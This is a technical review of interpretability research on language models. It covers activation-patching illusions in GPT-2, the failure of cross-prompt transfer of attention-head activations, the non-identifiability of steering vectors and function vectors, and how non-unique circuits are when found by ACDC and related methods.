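Many directions in an MLP's activation space are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on its output. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected.

Makelov and colleagues searched for directions that carry the order of the first two names in IOI sentences. S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send this information through the residual stream to the name movers in later layers. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues looked for one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it, and tested them on names and a sentence template absent from training.

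The table gives the average percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Patch | Reduction in logit difference | Predictions switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
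| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, keeping only what the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction behaves like the combined direction in the toy network. It loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction on an MLP with random weights and added the change it produced to the real MLP's output. That change had an even stronger effect than the direction in the trained MLP, so finding such a direction reveals little about what the MLP has learned.

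The direction in the residual stream passes the same checks. S-inhibition heads write to it, and it is close to the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names (the cosine similarity is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions). The residual stream at the last token is also a bottleneck, since everything that earlier layers send forward at that position passes through it. But patching this direction had a larger effect than patching the whole stream, so the size of its effect doesn't measure how much the whole stream transmits.

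Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Patching along one MLP direction could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, while patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. They also showed that these patches are closely related to a method that edits facts by slightly changing an MLP's weights. This could explain why such edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

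### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend distributed alignment search, a method some of them had developed. They argue that what Makelov et al. call an illusion is an ordinary feature of distributed representations, and that the test for it can reject good explanations.

They demonstrate this with the toy network. The output y depends only on h1 + 2·h3, so even the h1 direction has a disconnected part. Removing this part leaves (0.2, 0, 0.4). Patching with this vector changes y from −1 to −0.6, a fifth of the original effect. The misleading direction keeps two fifths of its effect, so the test wrongly ranks it above the h1 direction. If the remaining vectors are rescaled to length 1, both directions keep their full effect and the test can't distinguish them.

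This objection depends on treating all three hidden values as one component. Suppose instead that h2 and h3 belong to an MLP and h1 to the residual stream that bypasses it. Removing the disconnected part of the misleading direction then leaves only h3, and patching h3 does nothing, so the test works as intended. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion relies on where the boundaries between components are drawn, and that in the toy network a change of coordinates would make the misleading direction the real carrier. They defend the boundaries in real models by arguing that attention heads and MLPs tend to do different kinds of work.

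The groups also disagree about how to interpret the 4.2%. Wu and colleagues closely reproduced the results, with 70% of predictions switching for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP, but they interpret the MLP result as a failure to find anything. They point out that a large percentage reduction in a logit difference can be trivial. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several heads jointly send this signal, so no single component should be expected to switch the prediction.

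Wu and colleagues' own results for attention heads support that reply. Patching the combined attention output of layer 8 switched about 48% of predictions, but patching any single head in the layer switched none. Head 6, one of the S-inhibition heads, scored 0% alone and less than 20% together with head 10, although leaving out these two heads did the most damage. They conclude that the information is spread across heads. A score near zero on this measure therefore does not show that a component contributes nothing.

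Their criticism of the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that can only turn "Paris" into "Rome" for one prompt is weak evidence about how the model recalls locations.

Wu and colleagues agree with Makelov and colleagues that directions like the one in the MLP will be common. Makelov and colleagues admit that it is hard to define a true mechanistic explanation, and that the MLP might contain two real signals that cancel each other out. They consider this unlikely, partly because it would imply that nearly every MLP between two communicating components takes part in the task. Ahmad and colleagues reported components that consistently oppose each other, which makes cancellation somewhat more plausible, but their results concern separate components rather than directions within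 one.

The two groups mostly disagree about what to call the direction. The whole-MLP patch is more informative about where the name order travels. Swapping the names changes the MLP's activation, but that change does not push the output towards the other name. So although patching along this direction in the MLP weakens the correct answer, the evidence does not show that the MLP passes the name order to the name movers.

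### Moving an activation to a different task

So far, both prompts have called for the same task. A component might also hold the task itself, such as an instruction to add, in a form that would work in another prompt. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) tested this in the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using five families of tasks: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates and times.

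Quirke distinguishes four kinds of evidence about a head:

- **Necessity:** ablating the head damages one family of tasks more than the others.
- **Decodability:** a simple classifier can identify the task from the head's activation.
- **Same-prompt repair:** restoring the head's original activation undoes the damage from ablating it.
- **Cross-prompt transfer:** copying the activation into a prompt that requests a different computation makes the model perform the source prompt's computation.

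A patch can make the source prompt's answer more likely without transferring the computation, so claims of transfer need controls. One control uses a source prompt that requires the same computation as the target prompt. Another uses a source prompt that has the same answer as the original source but requires a different computation. Quirke also compared patches with random changes of the same size and required the model's top answer to change.

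On time problems in Qwen, ablating five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other problem families. Restoring the leading head's activation over the second half of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from ablating it, while restoring it at the answer repaired only 6%, which indicates that the head matters while the model reads the problem.

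Copying an activation from an addition problem into a subtraction problem did not transfer addition. The log-probability of the source's answer rose by 1.209, more than tripling its probability, but it rose slightly more, by 1.338, in the control where both problems used the same computation. Impossible answers also became more likely, so the patch seems to have moved general information about the source prompt.

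Other heads repaired their own damage almost completely and transferred next to nothing:

| Model and task | Share of damage repaired | Change in source answer's log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 0.82 | +1.209 (control: +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Mistral, dates | 1.02 | +0.001 |

In Quirke's main comparison, eight heads or sets of heads passed the repair test during prompt processing, but all eight failed the transfer test. The selected heads' activations usually separated the task families better than a scrambled-label baseline, but random heads from the same layers separated them at least as well as the selected heads did.

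A failed transfer is informative only if the method can detect a successful one, so Quirke ran two positive controls. In the first, adding a known task vector to Qwen's residual stream raised success on a comparison task from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task unspecified, but had no effect when the prompt requested the opposite comparison. For the second, Quirke trained three small transformers to add and subtract. One developed a compact signal for the operation, and adding the corresponding vector made the model use the other operation 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random control. The other two did not develop a strong signal, so Quirke could not use them to test the method. The main experiments copied a head's activation in a large model against an explicit instruction, and neither control did this.

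Quirke also added a vector for the inner operation to Qwen as it solved problems of the form (a ± b) × c. The model never gave the answer for the other operation in 32 trials in each direction, so the true rate is probably below 11%. The vector had almost no effect in one of the two directions, so that half of the result is weak. The model also never gave the other operation's answer in 32 trials with (a ± b) + c. A similar attempt with Llama failed before the intervention, so it provides no evidence.

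Only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task family received the full set of transfer tests, and the main results lack complete confidence intervals. Each family had just 25 items with fixed templates. Quirke did not test MLPs or many possible groups of heads, and does not claim that a transferable signal is absent from these models. The tests could miss such a signal if, as in the AND case, several components jointly determine the operation, because copying one of them into a subtraction problem leaves the others set to subtraction.

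### The finest claim that patching supports

As Joshi and colleagues argue, interventions support claims about a chosen readout over a set of prompts. The residual-stream result supports a fairly precise claim of this kind: in GPT-2 Small, on IOI sentences from one held-out template, the model chooses the wrong name about 75% of the time when the amount of this direction after layer 8 at the last token is replaced with the amount from the same sentence with the first two names swapped.

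The evidence about which heads write to and read from the direction also justifies the claim that, on these sentences, the direction helps carry name order from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. It does not show that this is the only route, or that the direction represents name order in other kinds of text. The claim for Qwen's time problems is less specific. During prompt processing, the head contributes something necessary for a correct answer, and restoring it repairs most of the damage from removing it. The patches do not show that this contribution is an instruction to add.

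## What does steering show about what a direction represents?

A patch copies an activation that the model computed on another prompt, whereas steering can push the model into states that no prompt produces. If adding a vector makes a model refuse more requests, the vector controls refusal under those conditions. Researchers often also conclude that the model represents refusal along that direction, meaning that its own computation writes information about refusal there and later uses it. This claim is more precise, and the steering result may not support it.

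### Making a steering vector

Steering replaces an activation h with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is the strength. Researchers usually make v from contrasting prompts. They run the model on prompts that call for a trait and on prompts that call for its opposite, record the activations at one layer and token position, and subtract one average from the other.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give an example pair of prompts for formality. One asks for a professional email summarising quarterly performance, and the other asks for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. The subtraction keeps every difference that recurs across such pairs, including the medium and the reader, so v may mix formality with other features, as a direction for honesty might.

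The effect of steering also depends on its strength. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours and had another model score the text from 0 to 100. As they increased the strength, the score for the intended trait typically rose, peaked and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped throughout. Steering did worst at imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, with an average score of 51, compared with 89 when they told the same model whom to play. The model clearly had the information it needed, so a failure to steer a behaviour is not evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

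### The null-space argument

If steering could reveal exactly which direction represents a trait, other directions should not have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that infinitely many do. For small α, the change in the logits is roughly proportional to the vector:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

Here o is the list of logits, and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of each logit's rate of change with respect to each coordinate of h. If a vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv, so v and v + v₀ change the logits by the same amount to first order. The null space of J is the set of all such v₀, and adding any of them to v gives another member of v's equivalence class.

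A model with three activation coordinates and two logits shows how different such vectors can be. Let

J = [1 0 0; 0 1 0]

so that the first logit depends on the first coordinate, the second logit on the second, and neither on the third. The vectors (1, 0, 2) and (1, 0, −2) both change the logits by (1, 0). Yet their cosine similarity is −0.6, which means that they point in broadly opposite directions.

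This example must have a null space because it has fewer logits than coordinates. Language models typically have more logits than coordinates (Venkatesh and Kurapath give figures of 50,000 and 4,000), so J could in principle have no null space. But they expect J to respond appreciably to only a small part of the space. Many directions would then have little effect on the logits, although adding a long enough vector along one of them can still have an appreciable effect.

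The Jacobian also changes from prompt to prompt. If another prompt had J = [1 0 0; 0 0 1], the two vectors would change its second logit by 2 and −2, and a researcher could easily tell them apart. In general, v and v + v₀ are equivalent only if v₀ lies in the Jacobian's null space for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that prompts largely share a null space because the model's weights determine it, but this has to be tested empirically.

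Steering could still identify part of a vector even if the shared null space were large. In the first example, every vector equivalent to (1, 0, 2) begins with (1, 0), so the results determine the first two coordinates and leave only the third unknown.

### Do real steering vectors behave this way?

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They steered each model with v alone and with v plus a random vector perpendicular to it, then compared the trait scores of the resulting texts. They measured the gap with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Researchers conventionally treat values below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.119 in one model and 0.131 in the other, although it reached about 0.7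 in a further experiment. They also report two vectors that produced similar trait scores despite having a cosine similarity of −0.54.

These results fit the null-space argument, but the random vectors may also have been too small to change the text much. They had length 1, and the paper does not give the length of v. If v has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by only about 6 degrees, so we would expect similar text. If v also has length 1, the addition turns it by 45 degrees, and the similarity is more surprising.

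It is also unclear how much steering changed the trait scores. An earlier version of the paper, which covered formality, politeness and humour, tested the random vectors without v, and the text scored between 96% and 101% as high as it did with v. A random vector has no particular connection to politeness, so most likely the scores hardly depended on the vector. The paper attributes some of its results to scores near the top of the scale. Two vectors that both leave a score unchanged will look equivalent whatever their directions, which could also explain the pair with a cosine of −0.54.

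Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the null space indirectly, from the covariance of the activations. Covariance shows the directions in which activations vary across prompts, whereas the Jacobian shows the directions to which later layers respond. In the toy network of Makelov and colleagues, an estimate from covariance would put the dormant h3 in the null space, although the output responds to h3 more strongly than to anything else. It would also leave the disconnected h2 out of the null space.

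Comparing logits is a more direct check, because adding a perturbation that lies in the null space should leave the steered logits almost unchanged. Venkatesh and Kurapath made this comparison using vectors matched in length. For formality in Qwen, the logits under the original and perturbed vectors were 40.93 apart, while the steered and unsteered logits were 43.73 apart. The perturbation therefore changed the logits nearly as much as steering did.

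Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that the visible part of a random perturbation changes many logits in unrelated ways, without pushing the text consistently towards or away from a trait. This is plausible, and it would explain similar trait scores even if the null space were small. But the vectors would then be equivalent only in their trait scores. A formality score reduces a whole text to one number, so many vectors can get the same score while producing different logits. The experiments therefore support the claim that trait scores can't single out one steering vector, but not the stronger claim that the model's outputs can't.

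Vectors with a demonstrated effect provide better evidence that different vectors can steer alike. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) made vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt and tested them on multiple-choice questions with Llama-2-7B-Chat. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. A related workshop paper, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that all seven types shifted answers in the intended direction on average, but often moved individual answers the wrong way.

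A researcher who had tried only one prompt type could not have justified calling the result "the" direction for the behaviour. The seven vectors may still share a component that produces most of the steering effect. One could test this by steering with the shared component alone, and then with what remains of each vector after removing it.

### Comparing vectors of equal length

Different vectors can have the same effect because they share a component, or because the model reacts similarly to many large disturbances. A matched control helps distinguish these explanations. It is an intervention of the same size, applied in the same place and made in a similar way, but without the content under test.

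Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, ran such controls on function vectors. To make a function vector, researchers give a model prompts with several worked examples of a task, find the attention heads whose outputs most help it perform the task, and average those outputs. Shih and colleagues used vectors for present-to-past conversion in Qwen2.5-7B and English-to-Spanish translation in Llama-3.1-8B, and added each one to prompts with shuffled examples, which might pair "dog" with "gato" and "cat" with "perro".

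They measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of another answer from the same task. They scaled the results so that 1 equals the average gain from a strong patch, which replaced the last token's activation at every remaining layer with the one from a correctly paired prompt. This patch made both models choose the correct answer on all 64 test prompts.

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, present to past | Llama, English to Spanish |
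|---|---|---|
| Function vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Same length: this prompt's own change from shuffled to correct | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Same length: average of that change over other prompts | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Same length: function vector for another task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Same length: random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |
| Function vector, shortened to the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
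| Activation from the correct prompt, copied in | 0.014 | −0.015 |

In Llama, the effect depended on the direction, since none of the four other vectors of equal length came close to matching the function vector's effect. In Qwen, three of the four did at least as well as the function vector, including the vector for a different task. The uncertainty intervals overlap too much to rank the vectors, but nothing suggests that the function vector was special. A direction that generally makes the model more likely to work out an answer from the query would fit these results as well as one that represents the past tense.

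If Shih and colleagues had used only a random control, the function vector's effect in Qwen would have looked specific to the task, because it scored 0.544 and the random direction scored 0.175. A vector built in the same way for another task is a stricter control, because it shares whatever function vectors have in common. The contrast between the models does not support a general conclusion, though, since Shih and colleagues gave each model its own task, layer and strength, chosen because steering worked well there.

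The last two rows concern the vectors' length. The function vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When Shih and colleagues shortened them to the natural length, the effect almost disappeared. At their original length, the first-order approximation behind the null-space argument may not hold, so two vectors with the same Jv could have different effects.

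Copying in the correct prompt's activation at the same layer also did almost nothing. Shih and colleagues conclude that steering can succeed without recreating the state the model reaches when it performs the task. This is true at the site they tested, but their test could not have detected such a state elsewhere. The patch changed only the last token, so later layers could still attend to the shuffled examples. The function vectors also came from heads in later layers than those where Shih and colleagues added them, so there was little reason to expect the natural activation at the earlier layers to contain the same signal. The vector might still resemble something the model uses in a later layer.

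### Following the meaning or the label

Another test asks whether the effect of a vector follows the meaning of an answer. Shih and colleagues offered two arbitrary labels and assigned the correct answer to label 0 in one prompt and to label 1 in its partner. Let g₀ and g₁ be the changes that steering causes in the logarithmic margin of label 0 over label 1 in the two prompts. They split these changes into two parts:

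S = (g₀ − g₁)/2 and T = (g₀ + g₁)/2

A vector that promotes the correct answer might give g₀ = 1 and g₁ = −1, so S = 1 and T = 0. A vector that promotes label 0 regardless of what the label means would give g₀ = g₁ = 1, so S = 0 and T = 1.

S was −0.315 in Qwen and −0.250 in Llama, so steering pushed slightly against the correct label. T was −1.094 in Qwen and 0.225 in Llama, so part of the effect stayed with a particular label. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment on 93% of the pairs and Llama on 70%. S became more negative when Shih and colleagues kept only the pairs the model had solved.

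This rules out the idea that the vectors carry a general "correct answer" signal. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they represent the task, since there is no obvious reason why a vector that makes a model produce Spanish words would help it choose between two arbitrary labels.

### When a direction works like a variable

Steering can support a stronger claim if the experiment tests how later computation uses the added vector. Shih and colleagues trained models on a task in which a series of moves changes a state, and the models learned to write out the state after each move. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves. The researchers then used a kind of steering to edit the activation at the token for the current bit, without changing the token itself. They added the difference between the average activations for the bit's two values, restricted to 16 dimensions.

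Changing the move that follows an edit tests whether the model uses the edited value as its current state. If it does, it should apply the new move to that value and reach a different result, whereas an edit that only pushed the model towards a certain answer would give the same answer whatever the move. Shih and colleagues found that the prediction usually changed with the move. In two versions of the task, the next bit matched the edited state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for edits of the same rank in other subspaces. The result held in a second model family, but not in models trained only on final answers.

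This supports the claim that these models store the bit in that subspace and compute the next state from it. The models were explicitly trained to write the state down, which made it easier to know where to look and what should happen next. A trait such as politeness has no exact update rule, so an experimenter would have to work out what else should change if the model represented the conversation as polite.

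Shih and colleagues also built a function vector for one version of this task. It produced the intended next state on 64% of new examples, but its cosine similarity with the subspace edit was only 0.254, and they conclude that it did not simply write to the same place. But the function-vector update was 2.19 times as large as the subspace edit, so its component in the direction of that edit was 2.19 × 0.254 ≈ 0.56 times the edit's size. That could be enough to account for much of the effect. Steering with this component removed would test that possibility.

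### From control to representation

The table lists results that, beyond evidence of control, would help support the claim that a model represents a trait X along v.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Adding v increases X | v controls X at the tested strength | Whether other vectors of that size would do the same |
| Matched controls have much less effect | The effect depends on the direction of v | Whether the model's own activations vary along v in a way that matters |
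| Swapping in the amount of v from another prompt changes X | Differences of natural size along v can affect X | Whether v carries X or something that accompanies it, and whether the patch opened a dormant pathway |
| Editing the amount of v has the varied consequences that a change in X should have | Later computation uses this value as X | Whether other directions also carry X |

The amount of v should also track X in ordinary text, including text where X and its usual companions don't appear together, such as a formal message to a friend. Such tracking is evidence that the information is present, but it doesn't guarantee that steering along v will control X. Braun found that behaviours were easier to steer when the contrasting activations were better separated along v. Bas and Novak found practically no relationship between separation and steering success across their 50 behaviours (r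 = −0.045). The two studies measured separation differently, and one used multiple-choice answers while the other scored free text, so they do not directly contradict each other. Together they give little reason to infer control from separation, or separation from control, without testing for both.

For Llama, the equal-length controls justify a fairly precise claim about which direction steers the output. Adding this function vector to the last token's activation at layer 8, at a length of about 20, gave 82% of the gain from the strong patch on 64 English-to-Spanish prompts with shuffled examples. None of four other vectors of that length gave more than 9%. For Qwen, the controls worked as well as the function vector, so the claim has to cover several directions. Neither result shows that the model represents the task along the vector at that layer, because the vector had almost no effect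 when scaled to the size of the model's own activation changes.

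## Can experiments pick out one circuit as the mechanism?

Different circuits can have the same effect, just as different steering vectors can. A circuit is a set of edges, and even GPT-2 Small has tens of thousands of edges to choose from. Wang and colleagues found their IOI circuit by hand, but algorithms can now search for a circuit many times. If a behaviour has only one circuit, every search should find it.

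### How an algorithm prunes a network

A widely used algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), removes edges one at a time. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe how it works. The researcher supplies pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and a threshold τ. The algorithm then takes these steps:

1. Start with the whole network and visit its edges in turn, from the output back towards the input.
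2. Replace the activation that the current edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. Keep all the edges removed so far corrupted as well.
3. Compare the resulting next-token probabilities with the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.
4. If the replacement raises the divergence by less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.

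The remaining edges are the circuit. A faster method, edge attribution patching, uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the edges at once and keeps the edges with the highest scores.

ACDC is greedy, meaning that it never reconsiders an edge it has removed, so it keeps only one of two redundant routes. Suppose it runs on a network that computes (a OR b), where a and b are both 1 on the clean input and both 0 on the corrupted one. If it visits the edge from a first, corrupting that edge has no effect because b is still 1, so it removes the edge. Corrupting the edge from b then changes the output, so that edge stays. If it had visited b first, it would have kept only the edge from a. Both circuits reproduce the network's behaviour, and which one ACDC returns depends on the order in which it visits the edges.

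The search order affects which circuit ACDC finds in real models too. ACDC normally visits the heads in a layer in order of index number, which is arbitrary. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, varied this order while searching for IOI circuits in GPT-2 at a fixed threshold. The circuits had 353 edges on average. Of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 174 appeared in all of them.

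### Circuits for rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether such structural differences reflect different mechanisms. Each of their prompts contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should predict the target. The words are grouped into four bands by how often they occur in the training text, and each prompt draws its words from a single band or, as a control, from a mixture of all four. The copying rule is the same in every case.

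The experiments used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. ACDC produced 75 circuits, one for each of three independent draws of words per model and condition. Every circuit outperformed 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and removing a circuit reduced the model's accuracy to zero or almost zero. The 70M model is a weak test case because it copied correctly only 30% to 67% of the time, depending on the band. The larger models scored at least 92.9%.

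The table shows how much pairs of circuits overlap, measured as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. It also shows the results of a transfer test, in which Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges found in all five conditions, added those found in only one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy on that condition and on the others.

| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Gain on own condition (points) | Gain on other conditions (points) |
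|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Circuits from the same condition overlapped slightly more than circuits from different conditions, and in the four larger models, circuits for rare words tended to be bigger. These differences don't show that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms, because the edges that seemed specific to one frequency band helped almost as much on the others. Equal numbers of random edges added only 1 to 3 points.

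The edges common to all five conditions were not enough by themselves, achieving only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the 1.4B model. But in every model above 70M, the edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the gap. The shared edges also include most of the known mechanism for copying. Previous-token heads record which word came before each position, and induction heads use that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. In the 1B model, every head classified as an induction head belonged to the core common to all five conditions.

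Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped last-token activations between prompts, both within and across bands. In the larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time in both cases. This is weaker evidence about the mechanism because the swaps worked best in late layers, where the activation may already contain the answer.

### Could the test have found a difference?

To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determines whether the model should copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, or ignore the context and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating attention heads in the last three of the four layers damaged only copying, and ablating the MLPs there damaged only the memorised answers, so the two rules used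 different components.

The same procedure detected this difference in all six models. Circuits found for different rules overlapped by 0.211 on average, compared with 0.789 for circuits found by repeated searches on the same rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The procedure can therefore detect cleanly separated mechanisms, but a pretrained model might mix its mechanisms in ways that are harder to detect.

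Bayat Makou and colleagues estimate that their transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points in accuracy, depending on the model. They found an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points, which was statistically significant in all five models. They attribute it to resample ablation, because it vanished under zero ablation and was not significant under mean ablation.

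That explanation is uncertain. Zero ablation reduced the three largest models to near chance, which left little to compare. Under mean ablation, the estimated advantage was larger in some models, at about 7 points in the 410M and 1B models, but it varied too much to be significant. The results support the claim that most of the copying mechanism is shared, but they don't rule out a small amount of specialisation.

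Transfer was also uneven. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 72% on the rarer ones. The rare-word circuits may have transferred better because they were larger. In a second task, subject-verb agreement, they were not consistently larger, and the common-word circuits transferred better in four of the five models. Edges specific to one band still transferred well in this task.

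### Testing components or connections

All these results come from edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the connections the algorithm selected. Many studies use a more lenient test, source-level evaluation, which keeps all of a component's outgoing connections if even one of them is in the circuit. The node-level test of the IOI circuit had a similar weakness.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that source-level evaluation gave accuracies 22 to 85 percentage points higher than edge-level evaluation for the core, the set of edges common to all five conditions. The largest gap was in the 1.4B model, where the core scored about 12% on the edge-level test and 97% on the source-level test. A researcher using only the more lenient source-level test would have thought this core was almost complete.

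A source-level score can still support a claim about which components matter, and such claims may be easier to reproduce. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 between sets of components found with different random seeds, across all twelve combinations of model and task. But when everything outside the circuit was set to zero, the scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00, so finding the same components repeatedly does not guarantee that they are sufficient.

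### Two IOI circuits with few edges in common

Chen and colleagues found one circuit for IOI, then searched for a different one by penalizing reuse of the first circuit's edges. Each circuit chose the correct name every time when all edges outside it were set to zero. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, but they shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits. Twenty such searches produced circuits averaging about 930 edges, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them.

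Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many distinct mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use, but their results also allow a weaker interpretation. Almost all of the second circuit lies outside the first, yet the network was only 46% accurate without the first circuit's edges, about the same as guessing between two names. So the second circuit can't simply replace the first. It may need some of the 96 shared edges, or the other edges outside the first circuit may interfere with it.

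The 11 edges common to all twenty circuits were enough to select the correct name over 90% of the time, and three of them were enough for 87%. Circuits with little overlap can therefore share a small core that accounts for most of their performance.

This core may work differently from the intact model. Its three edges run from the input to the first MLP, from there to head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Wang and colleagues identified this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of names it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, the head receives no input to determine where it attends, so it probably attends to all the words equally and suppresses the repeated name more than the other. That would be enough to pass the test, which only measures which of the two names scores higher.

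A stricter readout leaves fewer rival circuits. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues found pairs of IOI circuits with an overlap as low as 0.06 when the search scored circuits only on the correct answer. The lowest overlap was 0.34 when the circuits had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

### Why two studies disagree about interchangeability

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of a model. Mahale varied seven choices involved in finding an IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small: the discovery objective, ablation, corrupted prompts, evaluation metric, size threshold, prompt variant and random seed. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges.

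A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers were most important and how widely the mechanism was spread. The statements differed for 73% of circuit pairs. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common attributed it to late layers.

This might only show that the searches picked different members of one equivalence class, as Bayat Makou and colleagues propose for their circuits. Mahale rejects this explanation because the circuits succeeded on different prompts. Pairs agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015. Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance, given how often each circuit is right:

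κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is a poor test of whether circuits are interchangeable. Suppose two circuits are each right on 95% of prompts and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of prompts, which is the level expected by chance, so κ = 0. Yet swapping one for the other would not change average accuracy.

Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits also have low kappas. In the models above 70M, pairs agreed on 78% to 93% of prompts, but kappa was near zero for pairs from the same band and 0.15 to 0.27 for pairs from different bands. It's odd that kappa was lower within a band. One possible reason is that the circuits in those pairs come from separate draws with different test sentences, which would push kappa towards zero whatever the circuits do. Mahale adopted the same measure, and the seeds in that study also determine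 the prompts, so some of its pairs may have the same problem.

The studies differ mainly in the circuits they compare. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one discovery method and chose thresholds that preserved most of the model's accuracy. Mahale's circuits had between 10 and 10,000 edges, and their average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on size. A third of the circuits had only 10 edges. About half were included based on a metric called comprehensiveness. That metric rejected 13 of 3,960 candidates, while a sufficiency metric rejected 78%. Comprehensiveness usually measures the damage from removing a circuit, so many of these circuits may never have had to perform the task alone.

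Mahale also changed the ablation and the metric between searches, so some of the circuits were selected by different criteria. The results are therefore compatible. Circuits that pass the same demanding test can be largely interchangeable, even though searches across the full range of published settings also produce circuits that barely perform the task.

Mahale's practical warning still holds after this comparison. When circuit size was held fixed, 27% of pairs led to conflicting statements, compared with 42% for random circuits of the same sizes. Even a claim about early or late layers can depend on the analyst's settings.

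### Noise and non-uniqueness

Some disagreement between searches comes from differences between prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 Small separately for each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean effect. When they estimated the effects with gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

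Averaging over more prompts reduces this noise. With n independent prompts, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n, so 100 prompts would give a standard error of about 5% of the mean for a typical exact effect and 10% if the standard deviation equals the mean. This is precise enough to identify strong edges, but an edge with an effect near the threshold may be kept in one search and removed in the next. In the copying study, most band-specific edges were borderline in this sense. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked edges by a separate gradient measure, 59% to 84% of the band-specific edges would have missed a cutoff for circuits of the same size.

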